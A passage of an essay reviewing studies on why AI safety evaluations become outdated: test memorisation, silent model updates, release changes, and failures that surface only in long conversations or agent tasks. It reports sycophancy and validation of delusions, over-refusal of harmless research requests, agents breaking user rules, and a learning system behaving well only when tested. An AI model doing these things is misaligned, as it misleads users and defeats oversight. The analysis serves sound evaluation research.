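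Much of the drop probably occurred because the rewritten requests were harder: they were more realistic, and half of them also included a jailbreak. Developers could also have trained their models to refuse the 2024 requests, which would help explain a drop on new wording. But that can't explain why Llama 3 8B lost 0.09, more than the average, because Meta released it before the 2024 test came out.

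The same problem affects a much larger drop reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tested ten safety filters, the models that screen requests for harmful content. The filters performed up to 57 points worse on newly written requests than on published ones. The paper suggests that they may have trained on the published requests, but the new requests also framed their subjects differently, which may also have contributed to the drop.

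### Memorised questions

Models do memorise some tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked whether four base models (models that have had only the first stage of training) could write out test questions that were not in their prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, along with their solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The paper recommends also publishing a score that counts every leaked question as wrong. This score is a useful lower bound, but it can understate a model's ability, because the model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised.

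A test's age matters only relative to each model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) used tests that come out in a new edition every year. For six models, a measure of memorisation was 5–15 points lower on editions published after the cutoff than on earlier ones. Even a question published after the cutoff may not be new to a model, because the model's developer may have had private access to the material before it became public, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

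*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) showed that whether a model's scores drop after its cutoff depends heavily on how the questions are written. A drop is therefore not clear evidence of memorisation. The researchers collected mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and had an AI model turn the theorems into 1,643 multi-step problems. Across eight models, accuracy was 2.2 points higher on problems from papers published after each model's cutoff.

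Zhang and colleagues then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing words from the abstracts of 400 of these papers. On these questions, the three models they tested did worse after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On a similar set from an earlier study, three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points. Both kinds of question came from the same papers, so a change in the difficulty of the research can't easily explain why only one kind showed a decline. Having read an abstract helps a model complete its sentences but apparently not solve a new problem based on the same paper. Zhang and colleagues also found that rewriting the problems in an established coding test removed a decline that earlier researchers had reported.

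The equivalent safety experiment would compare a model's refusals of requests published before and after its cutoff, with the same kinds of request in both groups. No published study seems to have done this yet. One obstacle is a shortage of recent material. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tested a dangerous capability, whether AI agents can exploit 40 publicly known security flaws, but only three of the flaws clearly dated from after any model's cutoff. The paper doesn't give a before-and-after comparison because it would have counted those three repeatedly and mixed the effect of newness with that of difficulty.

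### Changed language and changed attacks

Apart from memorisation, language itself can change. For example, "gammon", a kind of ham, became a political insult in Britain. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 language models could recognise hate speech as it changed. Some of these models serve as safety filters, and developers use hate speech tests to evaluate others.

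In one experiment, the models classified 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as hateful or harmless. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts that a model catches with the share of posts it flags that are hateful. For most models, this score fell over the period for hateful posts and rose for harmless ones. GPT-4o's score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models relied on older meanings of words and missed newer ones.

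A simpler explanation for most of GPT-4o's decline is that a smaller share of the 2022 posts were hateful. The scores of one small model, which labelled practically every post harmless, imply that about 50% of the 2017 posts were hateful but only 29% of the 2022 posts. When hateful posts are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms, so the F1 score falls even if the model is just as good at telling the posts apart. GPT-4o's 2017 scores imply that it caught 81% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 31% of harmless ones. With the same rates in 2022, its F1 score would have been 0.63. A timing rule's average advantage changes in the same way when the mix of rising and falling markets changes.

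Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the models' average ranking on these posts with their rankings on four standard hate speech tests, whose posts are undated. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to −0.28, although every 90% interval included zero. Rankings on the standard tests were more similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.36. The researchers conclude that fixed tests are unreliable because language changes.

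The yearly scores put the models in a similar order on the 2017 and 2022 posts, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two rankings. This suggests that changes in language aren't why the standard tests disagree with the Reddit test. The standard tests would probably have predicted the 2017 ranking just as badly as the later ones. The disagreement may instead be due to where the posts came from or how people labelled them.

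Di Bonaventura and colleagues measured the effect of new words more directly by replacing one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models did so on more than 10%. They found no evidence that memorised data affected this result. But models also change their answers when only the date in the prompt changes, so some of these changes may not be due to the words being new. Repeating the test with familiar synonyms would show how many.

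Attacks also change over time. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) studied prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages to mislead AI agents that read them. It sorted 30,552 distinct injections found in real use by type, position on the page and goal. By the end of 2025, 481 combinations of these three features had appeared. Another 42, 72 and 19 appeared in the first three quarters of 2026. A test fixed at the end of 2025 would therefore lack 133 of the 614 combinations on record, though those 133 could be a small share of actual attacks.

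## Deployed models tested again after weeks or months

The reruns described so far used unchanged models, but companies often change their commercial models and don't always rename them.

Researchers usually reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. Every request includes a model name. A name with a date in it is supposed to always refer to the same snapshot, but the company can at any time change which snapshot a name ending in "latest" refers to.

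### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT at the time. In one task, the models had to think step by step and then say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

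These changes are much too large to be noise. Kaplan points out that Chen and colleagues also measured how often the same snapshot gave a different answer when asked a question again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Random switching at those rates barely changes a score based on 1,000 questions.

Critics objected that some of the changes were in the format of GPT-4's answers, not in its ability, and the study's figures largely support them. The average answer about primes shrank from 638 characters to 4, because the June snapshot did not follow the instruction to think step by step and gave only a verdict. It called about 99% of the numbers composite, and scored about 50% only because half of them were. Accuracy fell by 33 points between the March and June snapshots with the instruction, but by only 9 without it, from 60% to 51%.

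A second task was to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. With the instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in the March snapshot to 35% in the June one. Without it, accuracy rose slightly, from about 27% to about 32%.

The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The whole answer had to run, so stray text around a correct program could make it fail, and Chen and colleagues found more formatting mistakes in June. The drop therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but it still mattered to some users. A programmer can quickly delete stray text, but a product that runs the output automatically may stop working.

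GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions in June and did better on questions that require combining several facts, so the study does not show a uniform decline.

For the programming result, Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots of GPT-4, both available when they wrote. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) is therefore wrong to cite the result as a change that happened without any change of version. A user who requested the March snapshot by date could still get it, but one who requested just "GPT-4" got whichever version OpenAI chose.

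Smaller changes may be more typical. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT on standard language tests over several months, and Chen and colleagues note that most of the shifts it reported were below 5%. The notable shifts happened from March to April and from June to July, with little change in between. On one reading test, the score fell from 58% to 48% between March and April. This pattern fits occasional updates better than gradual drift.

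### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

During 2025, newspapers reported that some people had developed delusions, or had existing ones worsen, over long conversations with chatbots. Sam Paech, an independent researcher, built a test called SpiralBench to measure how chatbots behave in such conversations. The AI model Kimi K2 plays a trusting user drawn to strange ideas, and the tested chatbot replies 20 times. GPT-5 then scores each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. It rates the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

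Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), who included Paech, repeated part of this test in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. The original SpiralBench test of ChatGPT-5 took place in mid-August 2025, shortly after the model's launch. They tested it again in early October under the same API name, gpt-5-chat-latest, and compared the results from the two dates on the 14 opening messages that both tests had used.

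In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful by a margin the team describes as similarly large. ChatGPT-4o, an older model, had about the same results in both months.

Two research assistants also graded the October conversations. By their scores, helpful behaviour was ahead by only 2.6 to one, so the size of the reversal depends on the grader, though its direction doesn't, at least for October. No person graded the August conversations.

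Different people ran the two tests, and they may have used different settings. SpiralBench used the API of each model's own developer, while the Princeton team used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers. Kimi K2 might also have changed between August and October, and a different simulated user could have led the chatbot into a different conversation. Any of these could explain the reversal, but they should have affected ChatGPT-4o as well. If the October test had simply been gentler, ChatGPT-4o should have looked better, because it had plenty of room to improve. Its harmful behaviour outweighed its helpful behaviour by more than 40 to one in October.

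The judge is unlikely to explain the change, for the same reason and because GPT-5 graded the conversations from both dates. Luck probably does not account for much of it either. On the human scores, ChatGPT-5's October averages were 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful, with standard errors of 0.80 and 0.65. These errors are too small to reverse a ten-to-one balance, although a null test would have given a firmer answer.

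A change in the model is therefore the best explanation. According to OpenAI's documentation, the name refers to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so users could have known that the model might change, but they couldn't tell from the name when it did. It is still possible that some difference in set-up affected only ChatGPT-5. An outsider can't rule this out by repeating the August test, because the name gives access only to the current snapshot.

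The August result for ChatGPT-4o still held in October, but the one for ChatGPT-5 had become far too pessimistic. Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that changes like this make safety testing "practically for naught", although a similar change could make a future result too optimistic.

The team also compared the API with the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied messages back and forth by hand. OpenAI offers the two API names specifically so researchers can study how the models behave on the website. The table gives the average human score per reply in October, with standard errors in brackets.

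| Model and access | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

The gap between the API and the website is probably real for ChatGPT-4o, at nearly three standard errors on both measures, but could easily be noise for ChatGPT-5. The website can add its own instructions and filters, or switch sensitive conversations to another model. Testing only through the API would have made ChatGPT-4o look considerably more harmful than it was for most of its users.

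### A dated name and a reversed result

Asking for a dated snapshot should prevent such surprises. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports a case in which it apparently did not. (This is Liu Zewen, a different person from the Liu who studied investment strategies before and after launch.)

In Liu's experiment, an AI agent chooses among 11 ways of answering a question, such as working step by step. GPT-4o compares each answer with a standard one, and the agent then uses the winning approaches more often. Liu trained the agent on one kind of task and then on another, and measured how much the first round of training affected its final habits. A score of zero means the first round made no difference, and Liu calls anything above 0.5 a strong effect.

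In May 2026, the effect from text tasks to visual ones averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, it was exactly zero in all eight runs of the same experiment. Both batches requested the GPT-4o snapshot dated 6 August 2024 through a proxy, a service that passes requests on. Liu infers that OpenAI had changed the model without announcing it and calls this the only plausible explanation.

Another possible explanation for the eight exact zeros is that GPT-4o's verdicts stopped reaching the agent, so its habits never changed. This would fit the zeros better, because the agent picks its approaches partly at random and two training sequences should otherwise almost never leave it with identical habits. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu excludes a GPT-4o result as a data artefact because it was zero on two separate measures. The June zeros may have a similar cause.

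Another rerun makes the silent update even less likely. On 27 June, Liu requested the same snapshot through a second service, and the strong effect returned in all ten runs. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot itself, the change should have appeared there too, unless OpenAI had already reversed it. The first proxy may have failed or sent the requests to a different model. Liu presents the rerun as a check against OpenAI's official API, but writes in the paper's limitations that no such check took place.

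A model's answers can also change because of faults at the company that runs it. Chishti and colleagues summarise Anthropic's published account of three bugs that affected its model Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another put stray characters into the output. Users saw no change in the API. Such a fault might barely change an overall score. For example, if misrouted requests succeeded 60% of the time instead of 80%, the score would fall by only about three points even when misrouting was at its peak.

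Chishti and colleagues suspected another silent change in their own small test. A database program that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one day passed every check, and the version it wrote the next day failed one. But they found that identical requests could pass in one run and fail in another, so ordinary randomness explains the failure just as well.

### What a new release changes

When a company announces a new version of a model, users at least know that something has changed. They still need to know whether last year's results apply to the new version.

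*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that differed mainly in the protein: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one that was a toxin or came from an organism under the strictest controls. Each model received every request five times. The table shows how often the three Opus versions refused.

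| Protein in the request | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| High-risk | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were statistically indistinguishable, and they refused exactly the same requests when judged by the majority of the five attempts. Opus 4.7 refused all of these and 23 more, of which 21 involved harmless proteins and two involved borderline ones. A biologist who had tested Opus 4.5 could have predicted which requests 4.6 would refuse, but would have greatly underestimated how many 4.7 would.

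Weidener and colleagues call the stricter behaviour a regression rather than a safety improvement, because it blocked more legitimate research but no additional high-risk requests. It clearly hinders researchers, but the test could not have detected a benefit on high-risk requests, since the older versions already refused all of them and nobody tried to disguise the requests.

The refusals may have come from filters rather than the models themselves. Weidener and colleagues think the refusals reflect the whole route to the model, including any filters, and their results suggest that filters caused many of them. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave different outcomes in only 6 of 703 matched attempts, fewer than one would expect from a single model answering twice with some randomness. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a separate Anthropic model, refused 32.3% of the harmless requests, almost the same share as the two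 older Opus versions. On another set of 15 plainly dangerous requests, every refusal from an Anthropic model came from a filter. The three models may have given such similar results because they shared a filter.

All three Opus versions were tested in May 2026. If Anthropic had changed a filter since releasing Opus 4.5, the results would show how that model behaved in May rather than at release.

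Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used 726 requests that 26 professional testers wrote to provoke harmful answers. They gave the requests first to four models that accept both text and images, and later to a successor of each. People rated how harmful the answers were. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Older and newer model | Older | Newer |
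|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |

The order of the four families stayed the same, although the gap between the safest and the least safe shrank from 53 points to 36. The changes within each family are less certain, because seventeen people rated the older models' answers and twelve rated the newer ones. If the second group was stricter, the Claude and GPT models might not have become more vulnerable, and the other two families would have improved by more than the table shows. But a difference in strictness can't easily explain why some rates rose while others fell, so the families probably moved relative to one another.

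The paper also gives two sets of figures for the older models. Text-only attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 4% of the time according to the main text, but 30% according to the appendix, which is the source of the table above. The same attacks succeeded against GPT-5 26% of the time, so GPT-5 was far more vulnerable than GPT-4o by the main text's figures but slightly less vulnerable by the appendix's. By the main text's figures, the Qwen models did not improve either. Both sets show an overall rise in attack success for GPT and Claude.

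Some of that rise may come from fewer refusals. The newer GPT and Claude models refused far fewer requests outright than the older ones. A flat refusal always gets the lowest harm rating, while an attempt at a safe and useful answer can fail and be rated more harmful.

### Stability within model families

An old test may still be useful for choosing between developers if the order of the model families lasts while individual scores change. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. They tested 21 open models on four collections of requests and obtained over 7.1 million answers. They ran the models themselves, so no company could change the models during the study.

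Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusals and harmful answers varied less within a model family, even over several generations, than between families. They judge that one snapshot is "reasonably representative" of a developer's models as long as the developer's approach to safety training stays the same, but say they can't establish from their data whether it will. The table shows their results for three generations of similar-sized models from two families on OR-Bench and ToxiGen, two of the four collections.

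| Model | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | Harmless requests refused, ToxiGen | Harmful answers to toxic requests, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 17.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.9% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.9% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0.2% |

Every Llama model in the table refused more harmless requests than every Qwen model, on both collections. A developer who wanted few needless refusals could have chosen Qwen based on the results from any generation. The refusal rates were much less stable than this ranking. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, needless refusals fell by two-thirds on OR-Bench and by half on ToxiGen. Al Hasan and Biswas illustrate Llama's stability on ToxiGen with the change from 6.6% to 8.6%, omitting the rate of 17.1% in between.

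With so few generations to compare, the differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for needless refusals and 0.14 for harmful answers). The figures for harmful answers also depend heavily on the judge. Two judge models agreed almost perfectly about which models refused too much (correlation 0.99), but much less about which gave harmful answers (0.36).

Models from the same developer can behave very differently. In *RefusalBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the harmless requests, while its smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 4%. A buyer who assumed that one model's result applied to the other would have been badly wrong. The two models may have had different training or filters.

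A retest can also miss a real change. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason at length before it answers, on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. A difference appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour got worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan caused this change deliberately, and nobody has reported one like it in a commercial model. But operators do turn reasoning down to save time and money, so a retest that finds no change at the usual setting may not cover every way people use the model.

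### Which version developers tested

A developer's safety report describes the released product only if the developer tested that version. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared the safety testing of eight developers, using one 2025 model from each. It recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai ran their final rounds of biological and chemical risk tests on the released version. It recorded no such statement for Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

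The other four made no such statement, but they may still have tested the deployed version. DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed nothing about tests of these risks, which is a bigger gap than not confirming the version. Confirming the version also doesn't guarantee much by itself. Z.ai did so but, according to the institute's comparison, gave no details of what it had tested.

Even a full and accurate statement describes the model only as it was on the day of release. The behaviour behind one of the API names for GPT-5, OpenAI's model in the comparison, apparently reversed within two months. To know whether a safety report still applies, a user would also need to know about every later change to the model, its instructions and its filters.

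### Systems that learn during use

All of these studies assume that a fixed version exists, even if outsiders can't always tell which one they are using. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if there were no fixed version. At present, a company trains a model, freezes it, tests it and releases it. The released model may look up notes on earlier conversations, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same until the next update. With continual learning, the weights would change during use, so the model that people used in June would differ from the one that testers examined in January.

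The essay uses an imaginary programming assistant to explain how this could weaken safety. Suppose the assistant refuses a request about a security flaw, and the user replies that she is a security professional. Most people who say this are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from whether users are satisfied, it will gradually learn to give way when people object, even though nobody has attacked it. A model's learned refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else it knows, so ordinary learning could overwrite them.

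Testing more often may not solve this, because a system that learns from every conversation would also learn from the tests, and might come to behave well only when a conversation resembled a test. The essay suggests retesting a system once it has changed by a set amount since its last test, keeping detailed records of what it has learned, and separating the parts that produce safe behaviour from the parts that learn. It says that none of these ideas is fully developed.

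According to the essay, continual learning has not arrived at scale for the most advanced models, and its author thinks it is still fairly far off by AI standards. How serious the problem would be depends on how fast the system changes. If its refusal rate moved by a tenth of a percentage point a month, a yearly test would be enough, but if it moved by five points a week, a test would be out of date before anyone published the results. Nobody has measured this for a widely used system. A company could at least avoid teaching its system about the tests by copying it, testing the copy with learning switched off, and deleting the copy. Outside testers could do the same only if the company gave them a copy.

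## Short tests compared with longer use

Even if a model never changes, it can do well in a short test and badly in longer use. A long conversation can affect its fiftieth reply in ways that a test of its first reply would miss. People may feel differently about the model after a month. A failure too rare to show up in 1,000 tests could happen every day among millions of users. Investors face a similar problem when they choose how long to hold an investment.

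### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over 24 and 25 April 2025. It turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explain what went wrong.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the basis of the good results.

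By Sunday, early use had clearly shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the sycophantic version for roughly four days.

OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. One was training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates.

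The main problem was what the tests measured, rather than how long they ran. The flattery was obvious within days, and a short test for sycophancy would probably have caught it. OpenAI withdrew the model too soon for anyone to tell whether users would have come to like it less, or how it would have affected them over several months. The episode also doesn't show how often short trials mislead. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it did not report how well the trials of the others had predicted later use.

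### Approval now and effects later

Ratings can mislead because people usually give them before they know whether the advice was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated shop. A customer wants a television with a very sharp "8K" picture, and only the chatbot can see which models have 8K. If it falsely tells her that a cheaper set has it, she leaves happy and learns later that the set doesn't.

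Liang and colleagues scored each outcome, giving −1 for buying an unsuitable television and 0 for buying nothing. Buying a suitable one scored the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable set was available for $800 scored 0.8. As they trained a small model on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the outcome score fell below zero. When customers instead learned the outcome before rating the chatbot, both measures rose. Another language model played the customers during training, but people in a separate study also did better with the chatbot trained on delayed ratings.

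Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing holding horizons in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal signals to make it more or less relationship-seeking, which included joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with different versions for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

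After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead was only 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of the others had risen by 0.19. A developer who tested each version once would have measured a lead nearly three times as large as the one that remained after twenty conversations.

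Other measures followed different patterns. People became sadder about ending their conversations as the month went on, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, although most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Helpfulness ratings were about the same for warm and cold versions throughout the month, so a single session would have been enough to compare the versions on helpfulness. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to people's psychological or social health.

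*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. People assigned to a sycophantic chatbot felt better after each conversation than those assigned to a neutral one, but they reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The time people spent with others did not differ significantly between the groups. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of people who tried three styles of chatbot preferred the sycophantic one.

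Even in this case, a test shorter than three weeks would have found some of the evidence. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one were more inclined to ask it for advice instead of asking friends and family. This difference appeared early and lasted throughout the trial.

### Longer conversations

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models against a simulated user who kept pursuing a harmful request, either for specialised medical advice or about building a weapon. Depending on the model and request, 85–100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of fifty-first replies.

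Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone caused the decline. The user also kept pushing, and the conversation continued even after the model had given in, so a late unsafe reply could simply continue an earlier one. Like overlapping five-year returns, the 51 replies in a conversation are not independent. A single judge model graded all the replies, and the hostile conversation may have influenced its verdicts.

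Most of the change can come very early. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models with users who said they intended to treat themselves, and reports unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. Ranking models by their first replies could also mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5.4 Mini at first, but 96% of its initially safe conversations later became unsafe, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

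A first refusal is a much better guide to later behaviour for some models than for others. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often a model that initially refused went on to take an unsafe action during a long task with software tools. This happened after 8% of Claude Opus 4.6's refusals and no more than 10% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3.

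Testers can isolate the effect of conversation length by keeping the final request the same and changing only what comes before it. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. With another 350 earlier messages included, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of relevant cases, up from 30.0%. Adding 100 messages raised the share of replies that encouraged delusions by about 4 percentage points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping users cause harm.

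Only long conversations had 350 earlier messages to add, so the cases differed between lengths. Another chatbot had also written the earlier replies, often badly. Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often those replies showed the same behaviour, and some effect of length remained. Results for sycophancy vary between studies. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models tend to agree more when given any earlier conversation with the user.

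A longer test can also make a model look better. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages over 30 days, written as a fictional user who was gradually becoming psychotic. Three Claude models from the 4.5 generation began to treat the messages as signs of a mental health problem within six days and mostly kept doing so. Two GPT-5.1 models began to do so by day 14. None of the other ten had done so by day 20, but six did between days 21 and 26. The messages became more alarming over time, so the late improvement may only mean that the problem had become easier to recognise. The study also ran only one conversation per model.

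The length of a test can reverse a conclusion about what makes models fail. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) measured how often models gave in to users on medical questions. When the user cited several fake sources, the rate rose from 1.99% to 3.08% in single exchanges but fell from 8.69% to 5.67% in longer ones.

Response quality can decline during a conversation without a rise in harmful content. In a test of five-turn conversations with simulated children, *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) attributes most of the decline to generic refusals and a loss of emotional support, though Claude stayed fairly steady. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help ChatGPT detect risks that emerge gradually within a conversation.

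### Longer tasks

An AI agent may have to remember a safety rule while it works on something else. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up her inbox but get her approval before deleting anything. After dozens of unrelated messages, she asks it to continue. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 103 such situations, with no hostile users or hidden attacks. They varied the length of the history and whether the user repeated the rule, and ran every combination five times. The table shows how often the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

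| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
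| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

For every model except Llama, a long history did little harm if the user repeated the rule. The models failed mostly because they had to recall it. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens (pieces of text usually shorter than a word), so this can matter before an agent has worked for days.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found that agents' performance on both harmless and harmful tasks could fall by more than half once the history reached 100,000 tokens. Refusal rates rose in some cases and fell in others. An agent that refuses less often after a long history may also be less able to carry out a harmful request, so testers need to measure both how often it refuses and how well it performs the task.

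### What a clean test leaves open

Length aside, a short test also covers few uses. If a model passes every one of n tests, its measured failure rate is zero, but its true rate may not be. Suppose that each use has the same small probability p of failure and that the tests are independent. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

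(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million uses. The true rate could be far lower, but the tests can't show that. Bringing the bound below one failure per million would require about three million clean tests.

The tests must also be independent. Shen and colleagues built a safeguard that reminds an agent of earlier rules and checks its actions before they take effect. With it, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 515 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 0.6% on its rate of violations. But the 515 runs covered only 103 situations, each run five times. If repeated runs of the same situation nearly always have the same result, there are only about 103 independent tests, and the upper bound is 2.9%. Even a 2.9% rate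 would be a large improvement on 12.4%.

Small risks add up over a long task. Shen and colleagues show that if an agent has at least a probability ε of breaking a rule at each risky step, given that it has broken none so far, the chance of at least one violation in n steps is no less than:

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

At a violation rate of 0.3% per step, the highest rate compatible with 1,000 clean tests, the probability of at least one violation over 200 steps is 45%. This risk depends on the number of opportunities to break the rule, so a long conversation with no such opportunities doesn't add to it.

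### Forecasting rare failures

Developers can learn more from a test with no failures if they measure how close the model came to failing. A model may refuse a question almost every time but answer it once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of an answer the question's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful answer, a developer can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text, without generating thousands of answers.

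The highest elicitation probability in a set of questions tends to rise with the number of questions. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest probability expected among n questions, −ln p often shrinks by the same factor each time n increases tenfold. They estimated that factor from the ten highest probabilities in a small test and used it to forecast the highest probability in a larger one.

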